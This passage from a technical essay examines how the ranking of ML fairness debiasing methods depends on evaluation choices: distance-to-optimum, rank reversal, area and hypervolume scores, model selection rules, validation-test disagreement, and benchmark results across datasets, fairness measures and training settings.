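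Chance alone could change the order of the methods in the first version. DADV leads ADV by only 0.32, and the standard error of that lead is about 0.36, assuming random variation in accuracy is unrelated to random variation in fairness. ADADV's advantage over ADV in the second version is more secure because it rests on a fairness difference with a standard error of about 0.26. But the ideal point depends on the best observed scores, which are partly due to luck.

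In an appendix to *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues prove a lemma about the direction of the change. Suppose two models are at the same distance $r$ from the ideal point, and the ideal performance then rises by $b$. If a model's performance shortfall was $\alpha$ and its fairness shortfall was $c$, its new squared distance is

$$(\alpha + b)^2 + c^2 = r^2 + 2\alpha b + b^2.$$

Only the term $2\alpha b$ differs between the models, and it is larger for the less accurate one. Raising the ideal performance therefore favours the more accurate model. For instance, a model with 76% accuracy and 92% fairness and one with 74% accuracy and 94% fairness are both 10 points from an ideal of (82, 100). If the ideal moves to (100, 100), the first model is 25.3 points away and the second is 26.7.

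Raising the ideal fairness favours the fairer model for the same reason. On MOJI, moving the ideal point from the best observed scores to (100, 100) raises its accuracy by 24.3 points and its fairness by 9.1. ADV then ranks above ADADV because the rise in accuracy is larger.

When no method gets near 100% accuracy on a task, using 100% as the ideal makes differences in accuracy count for more in DTO, because part of every model's shortfall can't be removed. A hard dataset therefore shifts DTO rankings towards more accurate models, whether or not accuracy matters more there.

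### How a losing model can change the winner

When the ideal point comes from the best observed scores, a model's DTO depends on the other models in the comparison. If model A has 80% accuracy and 70% fairness, and model B has 76% on both, the ideal point is (80, 76) and B is closer to it. Adding model C, with 90% accuracy and 50% fairness, moves the ideal point to (90, 76), and A becomes the closest model.

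| Model | DTO without C | DTO with C |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 11.7 |
| B | 4.0 | 14.0 |
| C | – | 26.0 |

C comes last by a wide margin, but adding it makes A beat B, even though A and B haven't changed. C's high accuracy raises the ideal point's accuracy, which by the lemma helps A, the more accurate of the two. If the ideal is fixed at (100, 100), B beats A with or without C, since B's distance is 33.9 and A's is 36.1.

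The same thing happens with real results on BIOS in *Balancing out Bias*. One table compares ways of balancing the training data. Giving the two genders equal weight overall has a DTO of 0.089, slightly better than the 0.092 from giving all 56 combinations of profession and gender equal weight. A larger table includes a model that combines INLP with reweighting. Its gap of only 5.6 points raises the best observed fairness from 92.6% to 94.4%. When DTO is measured against the best scores in the larger table, the order reverses, with 0.106 for weighting the genders equally and 0.095 for weighting the combinations equally. The INLP model has a DTO of 0.107, worse than both.

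The ordinary model's DTO on BIOS is 0.093 in the first table and 0.110 in the larger one, although its accuracy and fairness are the same in both. Readers can't safely compare DTO values from different tables unless they use the same ideal point and scaling.

Decision analysts call this effect *rank reversal*. García-Cascales and Lamata (2012), in *On rank reversal and TOPSIS method*, describe it as a problem that arises when new alternatives appear after the selection has begun, and propose changes to the TOPSIS algorithm to prevent it. TOPSIS, devised by Hwang and Yoon, is a widely used method related to DTO that ranks options by their distances from both the best and the worst observed values. Shyur and Shih (2024), in *Resolving Rank Reversal in TOPSIS*, examine how the normalisation and the distance formula contribute to reversals, particularly when new, high-performing alternatives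 enter. *On rank reversal in decision analysis* (2009) shows that rank reversal also occurs in methods that don't use distances, such as simple weighted sums and a method for combining people's rankings.

With DTO as *Balancing out Bias* computes it, adding a model can cause a reversal only if that model sets a new best value on some score. A dominated model can't do this, because the model that dominates it is already at least as good on both scores. Another common normalisation, which Marler and Arora call the most robust, divides each shortfall by the range between the best and worst values. If the worst values come from the whole list of models, a dominated model that nobody would choose can decide the winner. For example, adding a model with 70% accuracy and 40% fairness to A and B gives fairness a range of 36 points and accuracy a range of only 10. A's 6-point fairness shortfall then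 becomes 0.17 and B's 4-point accuracy shortfall becomes 0.40, so A wins. If the added model instead has 40% accuracy and 69% fairness, B wins, 0.10 to 0.86.

Researchers can prevent all these reversals by fixing the ideal point and the scale before they see any results. Each model's DTO then depends only on its own scores, so adding a method to a benchmark can't reorder the existing ones. The fixed values still determine how much accuracy counts relative to fairness, but that weighting stays the same for every comparison.

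### The area under the performance-fairness curve

DTO scores a single model, so comparing methods by DTO still requires a rule for picking a model from each method. Han and colleagues propose avoiding this choice by combining the distances along a method's whole performance-fairness curve (PFC) into the area under that curve, which they call AUC-PFC. AUC-PFC is unrelated to the AUC that measures a classifier's performance.

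Draw a straight line from the ideal point to a model on the curve. The line's length is the model's DTO, and its angle shows how the shortfall divides between the two scores. Let 0° mean that the model falls short only on fairness and 90° that it falls short only on accuracy. With the ideal at (100, 100), X1 is at 24° with a DTO of 43.9, X2 is at 40° with 34.1, and X3 is at 74° with 35.4. As the line moves along the curve, it sweeps out the region between the curve and the ideal point. A narrow slice with angle $d\theta$ is almost a triangle with area $\frac{1}{2}\text{DTO}^2\, d\theta$, so the whole region has area

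$$\frac{1}{2}\int \text{DTO}(\theta)^2 \, d\theta.$$

(*Fair Enough* writes the integral of DTO without the square or the half. That formula adds up distances and doesn't give an area.)

AUC-PFC is the area under the curve, so larger is better. It equals the area of the rectangle that has the ideal point as its corner, minus the area between the curve and that rectangle's outer edges. Moving the ideal point changes every method's score by the same amount, so it can't change the ranking, as it can with DTO. AUC-PFC also separates methods that are hard to distinguish on a plot. On four-group BIOS, for example, it puts DADV slightly ahead of A-ADV, although their curves cross.

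One square point, meaning one point of accuracy by one point of fairness, is 0.0001 of the full area. Han and colleagues say that a gain of 0.0001 is equivalent to improving both scores by one percentage point, but such an improvement adds much more area to a curve. If all three of X's models gained one point on both scores, X's area would grow by 0.0173, because the gain extends along the whole curve.

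Some parts of a curve may be useless in practice, so *Fair Enough* also defines a partial AUC-PFC, which counts only the area that meets a minimum accuracy, a minimum fairness or a maximum DTO. In one example, the paper counts only the area where accuracy is above 49%. The partial score reintroduces a cutoff, but it still uses every acceptable model.

### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume is a closely related score from multi-objective optimisation. It is the size of the region that a set of models dominates, measured from a *reference point* at the bad end of the scales. With two scores the region is an area, and with three it is a volume. For X, with the reference point at 0% accuracy and 0% fairness, the area is

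$$82 \times 60 + 78 \times (74 - 60) + 66 \times (90 - 74) = 7068$$

square points, or 0.7068 of the total. The first term is the region where X1 offers enough fairness, the second adds what X2 contributes, and the third adds X3. Y's area is 0.7284, so Y wins.

If every model in set A is dominated by some model in set B, then B has the larger hypervolume because its region contains all of A's and more. This holds only if the reference point is worse than all the models. As with DTO, a better score doesn't imply dominance. When two methods' curves cross, we can conclude from the larger area only that the other method's curve isn't better everywhere.

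The reference point affects the ranking as a floor would, because only the area above it counts. The next table keeps the reference fairness at 50% and raises the reference accuracy.

| Reference accuracy | X's area (square points) | Y's area (square points) | Larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 968 | 984 | Y |
| 60% | 568 | 534 | X |
| 65% | 368 | 384 | Y |
| 75% | 112 | 84 | X |

A low reference point can also give useless models high scores. Suppose 71% of people belong to one class. A classifier that assigns everyone to that class has 71% accuracy and perfect fairness, so its hypervolume from (0, 0) is 0.71. That one model outscores all three of X's models. The problem is much smaller on BIOS, where such a classifier has only about 30% accuracy.

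The ranking also depends on how the points are joined. Hypervolume uses steps, which count only what the existing models achieve. A plotted curve often has straight lines between models, which add the area above the steps. With the reference point at (60, 50), X wins by steps, 568 to 534, but Y wins by straight lines, 694.5 to 692. Someone could reach the line between two models by applying one to a random share of people and the other to the rest. The mixture's expected accuracy is the weighted average of the two, and its TPR gaps are no larger than the weighted average. However, two people with identical features could then get different decisions by chance.

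Adding a model can never reduce a method's area, so trying more settings can only help a method's score. A fair comparison needs equal effort for each method, and an equal number of models may not be enough. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) used hypervolume to compare three ways of weighting training examples: equal weights, weights from a fixed formula, and weights found by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and recombines the best candidates. The study tested random forests on 11 datasets, with 20 splits of each dataset and 1,000 models per method on each split. The reference point was the worst possible value on both scores.

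When models were scored on accuracy and demographic parity, the genetic algorithm's weights had a significantly larger hypervolume than both equal weights and formula weights on 10 of the 11 datasets. This fell to two datasets when the fairness measure was based on false negative rates. The larger hypervolume may partly reflect a wider search, because the genetic algorithm tried different weights to find ones that scored well on both measures, while the 1,000 models with equal or formula weights differed only in their random seeds. Saini and colleagues also built each frontier from test results, so it includes models that looked good by luck and could not have been picked from validation data.

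### What the scores hide when curves cross

DTO compares methods using only one model from each. Suppose X gains a fourth model, with 80% accuracy and 69% fairness. Its DTO is 36.9, so X2 is still X's closest model and Y still wins by DTO. But for someone who needs at least 80% accuracy, the new model makes X the better method, since Y's fairest model that meets this requirement has only 64% fairness.

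An area score uses every undominated model, but it adds gains and losses at different levels of fairness as if they could offset each other. The next table breaks down the difference between the original X and Y hypervolumes, measured from (0, 0), by the minimum fairness that someone might require.

| Minimum fairness required | X's best accuracy | Y's best accuracy | Contribution to the difference (square points) |
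|---|---|---|---|
| 0–60% | 82% | 81% | 60 for X |
| 60–64% | 78% | 81% | 12 for Y |
| 64–74% | 78% | 75% | 30 for X |
| 74–80% | 66% | 75% | 54 for Y |
| 80–90% | 66% | 60% | 60 for X |
| 90–95% | No model | 60% | 300 for Y |

Y leads by 216 square points overall, but it gains 300 in the last row, where X has no model and so counts as having 0% accuracy. Without that row, X would lead by 84. Y's overall lead depends on a model with 60% accuracy, which matters only to someone who needs more than 90% fairness and can accept being wrong about 40% of people.

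## How much does the winner change when only the selection rule changes?

In *Fair Enough*, Han and colleagues compared four debiasing methods under seven selection rules, and each method came first under at least one rule. They reused saved models from *FairLib* and changed only the rule for picking one model per method, so the rule alone explains why the winner changes.

### Four methods under seven rules

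The task was to predict a person's profession using the four-group version of BIOS. Of the 72,578 people in the training set, 45% are men from wealthy countries, 39% are women from wealthy countries, 9% are men from elsewhere and 7% are women from elsewhere. The methods were INLP and three versions of adversarial training: ADV, DADV and A-ADV.

The fairness floors of 63% and 68% are 5 and 10 points above the ordinary model's fairness score, and the accuracy floors of 77% and 72% are 5 and 10 points below its accuracy score. Han and colleagues applied each rule to the validation set, then measured the selected models' DTO on the test set, with the ideal point at 100% on both scores. Smaller values are better in every row except the last.

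| Selection rule | INLP | ADV | DADV | A-ADV | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest DTO | 41.9 | 39.0 | 37.9 | 36.9 | A-ADV |
| Highest accuracy | 41.9 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 | INLP |
| Highest accuracy, fairness above 63% | 52.6 | 43.3 | 41.0 | 39.5 | A-ADV |
| Highest accuracy, fairness above 68% | 52.6 | 41.8 | 40.5 | 39.0 | A-ADV |
| Highest fairness | 70.2 | 49.4 | 39.9 | 62.1 | DADV |
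| Highest fairness, accuracy above 77% | 41.9 | 41.2 | 40.4 | 43.8 | DADV |
| Highest fairness, accuracy above 72% | 41.9 | 41.2 | 41.9 | 42.8 | ADV |
| No selection (AUC-PFC, larger is better) | 39.8 | 43.6 | 44.5 | 44.0 | DADV |

Changing the rule can matter much more than changing the method. Under each of the highest-accuracy and two accuracy-floor rules, the best and worst methods are at most 3.5 points apart. But A-ADV ranges from 36.9 to 62.1, depending on the rule. If one paper reported A-ADV's fairest model and another reported INLP's most accurate one, INLP would look 20 points better. If they instead reported A-ADV's smallest-DTO model and INLP's fairest one, A-ADV would look 33 points better.

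A-ADV wins most often, but it is 22.2 points behind the winner under the highest-fairness rule. DADV is the steadiest method and is never more than 2.8 points behind the winner.

The seven rows are not independent tests, because INLP has the same model in four of them, with 81.4% accuracy and 62.4% fairness. That model ranks last under the smallest-DTO rule and first under the highest-accuracy rule, although its DTO is 41.9 both times. It moves up because the highest-accuracy rule picks barely debiased models from the other three methods, and these are farther from the ideal point.

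### Picking a model and scoring it are separate decisions

In each row of the table, one rule is used to select the models and DTO is used to rank them. Where the two criteria differ, the ranking can depend on something the rule doesn't measure. Under the highest-accuracy rule, all four models have about 81.4% accuracy, so their order depends on fairness. INLP wins because its model happens to be 3 to 4 points fairer than the others, although fairness played no part in selecting it.

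The highest-fairness rule has the opposite problem, because it can select models with very low accuracy. INLP's model has 100% fairness but only 29.8% accuracy, and A-ADV's has 99.0% fairness and 37.9% accuracy. Their low accuracy puts both far from the ideal on DTO. DADV has the best DTO under this rule, despite its lower fairness of 88.6%, because it kept 61.8% accuracy. The model without debiasing is about 45.7 points from the ideal, which is closer than the fairest models from INLP, ADV and A-ADV.

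Ranking the selected models by the score the rule maximised is arguably more natural, and it changes the winner in four of six cases.

| Selection rule | Winner by DTO | Winner by the score the rule maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Highest accuracy | INLP | ADV (81.5% accuracy) |
| Highest accuracy, fairness above 63% | A-ADV | DADV (73.4% accuracy) |
| Highest accuracy, fairness above 68% | A-ADV | A-ADV (70.0% accuracy) |
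| Highest fairness | DADV | INLP (100.0% fairness) |
| Highest fairness, accuracy above 77% | DADV | DADV (about 64.7% fairness) |
| Highest fairness, accuracy above 72% | ADV | DADV (67.0% fairness) |

Changing how the models are ranked moves INLP from last to first under the highest-fairness rule, but INLP no longer wins under the highest-accuracy rule. A-ADV wins under two rules instead of three, including the smallest-DTO rule, where the two ways of ranking are the same. A paper therefore has to state both how it picked its models and how it ranked them.

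AUC-PFC, which needs no selected model, puts DADV ahead of A-ADV by 44.5 to 44.0. Han and colleagues report no standard deviation for these areas, though, and the result may depend on how much the useless end of a curve counts. The seven test results for each method allow a rough check. Measured from 0% accuracy and 0% fairness, the area that A-ADV's selected models dominate is larger, 0.699 to 0.686. If only accuracy above 49% counts, DADV leads by 0.252 to 0.237, because A-ADV's model with 37.9% accuracy no longer contributes. (The published areas must use some other boundary, since both methods dominate well over 0.45 of the full square.)

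### Many of the leads are within the noise

The same saved models will always give the same winners, but retraining the models might change the winners, since the standard deviations in the *Fair Enough* appendix are large.

| Selection rule | Method | Test accuracy (%) | Test fairness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest DTO | DADV | 68.1 ± 5.5 | 79.5 ± 6.8 |
| Smallest DTO | A-ADV | 69.7 ± 4.9 | 78.8 ± 7.7 |
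| Highest accuracy, fairness above 68% | DADV | 69.7 ± 2.9 | 73.2 ± 6.8 |
| Highest accuracy, fairness above 68% | A-ADV | 70.0 ± 3.3 | 75.0 ± 3.9 |
| Highest fairness | DADV | 61.8 ± 3.7 | 88.6 ± 3.7 |
| Highest fairness | A-ADV | 37.9 ± 9.1 | 99.0 ± 1.2 |

Under the smallest-DTO rule, A-ADV is 1.6 points more accurate than DADV and 0.7 points less fair. With five runs each, the standard errors of those differences are about 3.3 and 4.6 points. A-ADV's one-point lead in DTO is therefore very weak evidence that it would win again, and its lead under the 68% fairness floor is no stronger.

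DADV's advantage over A-ADV under the highest-fairness rule is much clearer. The 23.9-point difference in accuracy is more than five standard errors. DADV's lead over ADV is less certain, because ADV's accuracy under this rule is 51.6% with a standard deviation of 16.5.

INLP has a standard deviation of 0.0 throughout because its results come from a single run. Han and colleagues explain in the *FairLib* paper that INLP's results after a given number of rounds depend heavily on the random seed, so averaging over seeds at a fixed number of rounds would mix very different models. They considered choosing the number of rounds separately for each seed, but thought this might be unfair to the other methods, which use fixed settings. This reasoning is sensible, but it leaves the method most sensitive to the seed with no estimate of its variation.

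Under the highest-accuracy rule, INLP wins because it is 2.9 points fairer than ADV. If INLP's fairness varied as much as ADV's, which has a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the difference between one run and a five-run average would have a standard error of about 1.9 points. INLP's lead would then be about one and a half standard errors, and the true uncertainty is probably larger.

The large deficits are more convincing than the narrow wins. Under both fairness floors, INLP is at least 15 points less accurate than every adversarial method. INLP is therefore about level with the adversarial methods, or somewhat better, when the rule prioritizes accuracy, but far behind when it requires a moderate gain in fairness. This part of the change in ranking is probably real, though it also needs repeating with more INLP runs. It is still unclear which of the three adversarial methods is best under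 most of the rules.

### The validation set often has a different winner

Han and colleagues used the validation set to pick a model for each method, and the test set to rank the methods. Someone who has to choose a method before seeing test results would rank them on the validation set too. The appendix to *Fair Enough* gives both sets of scores. Under four of the seven selection rules, the method with the smallest DTO on the validation set is different from the one with the smallest DTO on the test set.

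| Selection rule | Smallest DTO on validation data | Smallest DTO on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest DTO | A-ADV (39.5) | A-ADV (36.9) |
| Highest accuracy | ADV (48.8) | INLP (41.9) |
| Highest accuracy, fairness above 63% | DADV (43.5) | A-ADV (39.5) |
| Highest accuracy, fairness above 68% | A-ADV (42.2) | A-ADV (39.0) |
| Highest fairness | DADV (42.7) | DADV (39.9) |
| Highest fairness, accuracy above 77% | ADV (46.5) | DADV (40.4) |
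| Highest fairness, accuracy above 72% | A-ADV (44.1) | ADV (41.2) |

Under the highest-accuracy rule, INLP ranks last on the validation set but first on the test set. Under the 72% accuracy floor, A-ADV drops from first on the validation set to last on the test set. The winner still depends on the rule when we use only validation scores. However, INLP never wins on the validation set, so only on the test set does each method win at least once.

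Changes in fairness between the two sets cause nearly all of this reordering. The models' accuracy differs by at most 1.1 points. Their fairness is higher on the test set, as expected with larger groups, but the increase is uneven, ranging from 0.6 to 8.0 points if we exclude the highest-fairness rule. When the rule selects each method's most accurate model, INLP wins because its fairness rises by 8.0 points, while the three adversarial methods each gain a little over 4.

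ADV's only win came about in a similar way. Lowering the accuracy floor from 77% to 72% led to the selection of a more heavily debiased DADV model. On the validation set, this change lost 6.2 points of accuracy and gained 6.8 points of fairness. On the test set, it lost the same 6.2 points of accuracy but gained only about 2.3 points of fairness, and DADV's DTO rose from 40.4 to 41.9. ADV had no fairer model that met the lower floor, so its selected model stayed the same and won with a DTO of 41.2.

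Choosing the wrong method on the validation set has a modest effect. In the four cases where the validation and test winners differ, the validation winner is 0.8 to 2.7 points farther from the ideal on the test set than the test winner. That gap is small compared with the effect of a bad selection rule, but it is as large as most of the winners' leads in the first table.

Two of the wins may also depend on how Han and colleagues applied the floors. When accuracy must exceed 72%, the rule should pick the fairest DADV model that qualifies. The selected model has 73.7% accuracy and 64.2% fairness on the validation set. But the DADV model selected under the 63% fairness floor has 73.0% accuracy and 66.0% fairness, so it appears to qualify and is fairer. Its test DTO is 41.0, which would have beaten ADV's 41.2.

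The 63% fairness floor has the same problem in reverse. For both DADV and A-ADV, the model listed under the 72% accuracy floor appears to meet the fairness floor with higher accuracy than the model selected for that floor. With those models, DADV would win, with 41.9 to A-ADV's 42.8. Han and colleagues may have applied the floors to each run before averaging, since an average can meet a floor that some of its runs miss, or the exact floors may have been slightly higher than the rounded ones in the paper. In either case, a small difference in procedure could change the winner in two of the seven rows.

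### Selection rules for ordinary models

The selection rule also matters without debiasing. Zong and colleagues compared three selection rules on the ordinary models in MEDFAIR, judging each rule by overall AUC, the worst group's AUC and the gap between the best and worst groups.

One rule picks the model with the best overall performance. The second picks the model with the smallest DTO, but the axes here are the groups' AUCs instead of accuracy and fairness, and the ideal point combines the best AUC that any model achieved for each group. The third, *minimax Pareto selection*, picks the undominated model whose worst-off group has the highest AUC:

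$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in P} \; \min_{s} \; \text{AUC}_s(h),$$

where $P$ is the set of models that no other model dominates on the groups' AUCs, and $\text{AUC}_s(h)$ is the AUC of model $h$ on group $s$.

The idea comes from *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro, 2020), which uses it during training to find weights on the groups' losses that make the largest loss as small as possible. Zong and colleagues apply the same goal to models they have already trained.

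Three invented models show how the rules differ.

| Model | AUC in group 1 | AUC in group 2 | Overall AUC | DTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 92 | 78 | 90 | 6.0 |
| M2 | 89 | 83 | 88 | 3.2 |
| M3 | 86 | 84 | 86 | 6.0 |

The overall rule picks M1, DTO picks M2 and minimax picks M3. Discarding dominated models matters only when models tie. A model with an AUC of 84 in both groups would tie with M3 on the worst-off group, but it would be discarded because M3 does better in group 1. *OxonFair* (2024), a paper on a fairness toolkit, describes a slightly different tie-break, which picks the model with the highest overall accuracy among those that maximise the lowest group accuracy. Neither version favours a model for levelling down, which means doing worse on the better-off group without doing better on the worst-off one.

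The ten datasets include chest X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. Zong and colleagues analyzed each dataset separately by age, sex, race or skin type where those labels existed, which gave 18 dataset-attribute pairs. For each pair, they searched over 20 training runs with different learning rates and averaged the results over three random seeds.

To compare the rules, they ranked them from 1 (best) to 3 within each pair and averaged the ranks. A Friedman test then checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. If they do, a Nemenyi test identifies which rules differ. For $k$ rules and $N$ pairs, two rules differ significantly if their average ranks are farther apart than

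$$q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}},$$

where $q$ is about 2.34 for three rules at the 5% level. With 18 pairs, the required difference is about 0.78.

| Selection rule | Rank on overall AUC | Rank on worst-off group's AUC | Rank on AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall performance | 1.56 | 2.53 | 2.29 |
| Smallest DTO | 2.19 | 1.93 | 2.05 |
| Minimax Pareto | 2.29 | 1.49 | 1.65 |

For the worst-off group, minimax beats the overall rule by 1.04 ranks, more than the 0.78 required for significance. It is also 0.64 ranks better on the gap and 0.73 ranks worse on overall AUC, but neither difference is significant. Zong and colleagues conclude that helping the worst-off group need not reduce overall performance much. But the difference in overall AUC is only just below the threshold, so its lack of significance is poor evidence that minimax does not reduce overall performance.

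Ranks also ignore the size of each difference. In the published averages, minimax raised the worst-off group's AUC in 14 of the 18 pairs, and the mean change across all 18 was a gain of about 1.1 points. Overall AUC fell by 0.5 to 0.7 points on average, depending on which of two inconsistent figures for one pair is correct. The median gain for the worst-off group was only about half a point. All six changes of more than 2 points, which range from a loss of 6.8 to a gain of 8.0, come from datasets with 550 or fewer scans, where the validation sets are tiny.

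The two chest X-ray datasets are the most informative because they have more than 200,000 images each. Minimax helped the worst-off group in all six of their pairs, but by only 0.1 to 0.6 points. Overall AUC fell by about 0.6 points on average, more than the worst-off group's average gain of 0.3.

The experiment may understate how much the rules differ. Zong and colleagues stopped each training run when the worst-off group's validation AUC had not improved for five epochs (passes over the training data). So even the models they later picked by overall performance came from runs whose stopping point depended on the worst-off group's AUC.

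These results matter for debiasing even though the models were ordinary. If researchers picked debiased models by the worst-off group's AUC and ordinary models by overall AUC, they would credit debiasing with an improvement that came from the selection rule. When Zong and colleagues later compared debiasing methods, they avoided this by using minimax selection for every method, including the ordinary model.

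## Does a ranking survive new datasets, fairness measures, training settings and random seeds?

Even when the selection rule is fixed, the winning method can change with the dataset, the fairness measure, the training settings and the random seed. Most of the evidence comes from yes-or-no predictions on tables of personal data, where experiments take less computation than on text.

In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested 17 methods on eight tasks. The tasks come from five datasets, three of which they used twice with different protected attributes. The datasets cover income (Adult), reoffending (COMPAS), credit risk (German), bank marketing and use of medical care. For each task they trained seven types of classifier and ran each method 50 times, splitting the data afresh each time. They compared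 methods by the average of those runs, so they used no selection rule.

### A baseline that ignores predictions at random

Chen and colleagues used Fairea, a procedure that Hort and colleagues proposed in 2021, to judge whether a gain in fairness was worth the loss in accuracy. Anyone can make a classifier fairer by ignoring some of its predictions, so a debiasing method should at least do better than that.

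1. Train an ordinary model and record its accuracy and its fairness gap.
2. Replace a random 10% of its predictions with the majority class. Do the same for 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%.
3. Plot the results and join them into a line, the baseline.
4. Put the debiased model on the same plot and see which region it falls in.

Suppose a bank's model is 80% accurate and lends to 50% of men and 30% of women, and 60% of applicants would default. If the bank replaces a random half of the model's decisions with refusals, it lends to 25% of men and 15% of women. The gap between men and women falls from 20 points to 10, and accuracy falls to about 70%. If the bank refuses everyone, the gap is zero and accuracy is 60%.

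A debiased model is a "win-win" if it beats the ordinary model on both accuracy and fairness, and a "lose-lose" if it is worse on both. If it is more accurate but less fair, the trade-off is "inverted". If it is fairer but less accurate, the trade-off is "good" above the baseline and "poor" below it. With a gap of 10 points, for example, 76% accuracy is a good trade-off and 66% is a poor one.

Fairea also measures the size of each good trade-off as the area enclosed by the baseline and two lines drawn to it from the model, one straight down and one straight across. A larger area is better. For the model with 76% accuracy, the area is a triangle with two sides of 6 points, or 18 square points. A model with 70% accuracy and a gap of 4 points also gets 18. When the baseline is straight, the area depends only on the model's height above it, so ranking by area is the same as ranking by a weighted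 sum of accuracy and fairness. The weights depend on the baseline's slope, which is different for every dataset.

On the bank marketing data, for example, always predicting "no" is 87.3% accurate, and the ordinary models in *FairRF* reached only about 90%. A method that loses more than about three points of accuracy is therefore less accurate than every point on the baseline. Chen and colleagues found the worst trade-offs on this dataset and attributed them to its unequal class sizes. The difficulty of beating the baseline may be part of the explanation.

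Fairea doesn't work for every fairness measure. Chen and colleagues planned to pair five performance measures with four fairness measures, making 20 pairs. One of the fairness measures was the difference in error rates between groups. If 60% of group A and 30% of group B would repay a loan, refusing everyone is wrong about 60% of A and 30% of B. The gap is 30 points even though everyone gets the same decision, so Fairea has no sensible baseline for this measure. Chen and colleagues dropped the five pairs that use it, which left 840 scenarios (eight tasks, seven classifiers and 15 pairs).

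### Different tasks have different winners

The table shows which method most often had the best result on each task.

| Task | Method most often best | How it works | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | Prejudice Remover | Penalises dependence on the group during training | 20% (tied with ROC-AOD) |
| Adult, race | Disparate Impact Remover | Edits the input features | 46% |
| COMPAS, sex | Optimized Pre-processing | Edits features and labels | 77% |
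| COMPAS, race | Fairway | Removes ambiguous training examples, then optimises accuracy and fairness together | 66% |
| German, sex | MFC-SR | Trains for a chosen fairness measure | 63% |
| German, age | MFC-SR | As above | 67% |
| Bank, age | CEO-FNR | Changes some outputs to even out false negative rates | 57% |
| Medical care, race | ROC-AOD | Changes uncertain predictions in favour of the disadvantaged group | 39% |

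Fairway was best in 30% of all scenarios, more than any other method, although it led on only one task. Optimized Pre-processing led by a wide margin on COMPAS with sex as the protected attribute, but was never best on Adult or German.

Even the 30% figure includes ties, because Fairea doesn't rank win-win results against each other. The published shares add up to well over 200%, so on average more than two methods tied for first.

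Reweighting ranks first when methods are instead compared by how often they achieve a win-win or a good trade-off. It did so in 77% of its runs, but it was the best method in only 13% of scenarios. Reweighting would be safer for someone who can try only one method, but anyone able to try several on their own data might start with Fairway.

Chen and colleagues compared each run with the ordinary model's average, and a quarter of all runs were lose-lose, meaning worse on both accuracy and fairness. The share ranged from 12% for reweighting to 68% for one version of CEO. If chance affected accuracy and fairness independently, a method that did nothing would also be lose-lose in about a quarter of its runs, so chance could account for the overall figure but not for the 68%. Tests on the full sets of 50 runs are better evidence: the methods significantly improved fairness in 46% of cases and significantly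 reduced performance in 53%.

### Different fairness measures have different winners

Learning Fair Representations, a method that rewrites the data to hide group membership, had the best average rank of the 17 methods on demographic parity, about 2, but an average rank of about 15 on the difference in error rates.

Methods tend to do well on the fairness measure they target. The version of ROC that targets demographic parity worsened both accuracy and parity in 1.3% of runs, but worsened both accuracy and average odds in 22.6%. The version that targets average odds worsened both accuracy and average odds in 17.3% of runs, and both accuracy and parity in 32.0%.

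Some fairness measures can replace each other. In the same study, changes in average odds and in equal opportunity had a correlation of 0.91, and the correlation was positive for every combination of task and classifier. Changes in the error-rate difference, however, had a weak negative correlation with all three other measures. A method's rank also depends on the performance measure. A third version of ROC ranked about 2nd on recall averaged over the two classes and about 11th on accuracy.

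The *FairRF* results fit this pattern. Reweighting, which led on demographic parity, makes the outcome independent of the group in the training data. The post-processing method that led on average odds adjusts predictions to equalise the odds. No method clearly led on equal opportunity, which neither of these two methods targets on its own.

A change of measure can also shrink a lead without reversing it. With accuracy as the performance measure, the evolved weights of Saini and colleagues won on 10 of 11 datasets under demographic parity, but on only two under false negative rates. With AUROC instead, they won on seven under demographic parity and five under false negative rates. In a statistical model fitted to all the experiments, the advantage of evolved weights depended on the fairness measure, but there was no clear evidence that it depended on the performance measure.

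Saini and colleagues suggest that parity is easier to improve because a model can level down, accepting fewer people from the favoured group without accepting more from the other. In their example, a model accepts neither of the two people in group A and three of the four in group B. After reweighting, it still accepts nobody in A and accepts only one person in B. The parity gap falls from 75 to 25 percentage points, while accuracy stays at 67%.

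### Training settings

Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one behind *Fair Enough*, tried to make comparisons more consistent in *FFB*. Earlier papers had reported accuracies on Adult that differed by as much as 17 points, partly because they prepared the data differently. The Fair Fairness Benchmark uses the same data preparation and training procedure for every method, and the team ran 45,079 experiments on 14 combinations of dataset and task.

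They concluded that HSIC had the best overall trade-off, although it did less well on images. HSIC (Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion) measures whether people with similar predictions tend to belong to the same group, and the method adds this measure to the training loss. Adversarial training gave scattered results that its trade-off setting barely controlled.

Ganesh, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Different Horses for Different Courses*, objected that the benchmark used only one set of training settings per dataset and pooled results across datasets. They reused its code to test seven methods on seven datasets. On each dataset, they ran every method with seven combinations of batch size, learning rate and network architecture, and three values of the method's trade-off setting, for a total of 21 configurations. Batch size is the number of examples the model processes before each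 update to its weights, and the learning rate sets the size of the update.

On Adult, HSIC was ahead at the benchmark's own settings. At other settings, Prejudice Remover and DiffDP, which adds the parity gap to the loss, did as well as HSIC or better. With very large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had done well failed to converge. At those settings, adversarial training and LAFTR, which learns a representation that hides group membership, had good fairness scores, although neither had stood out before.

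HSIC was not the clear leader on COMPAS or German. Ganesh and colleagues point out that these are small datasets with small batches, and HSIC estimates dependence from pairs of people within a batch. Their batches of 1,024 for Adult each contain 523,776 pairs, while their batches of 32 for COMPAS and German contain only 496. Having so few pairs is a plausible reason for HSIC's weakness on these datasets. It would also explain why the weakness did not show in the pooled results, since most of the benchmark's datasets are large.

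LAFTR did poorly on most datasets but well on COMPAS, which they suggest is because COMPAS has the fewest input features. This explanation is less convincing, because Han, Chi and colleagues report 405 features for COMPAS after preparation, compared with 101 for Adult and 58 for German.

Ganesh and colleagues then kept only the undominated models from each method's whole search. DiffDP, Prejudice Remover and HSIC all had excellent trade-offs on Adult, and all seven methods were competitive on German. So HSIC is still a good choice on Adult, but its lead there was partly due to the settings.

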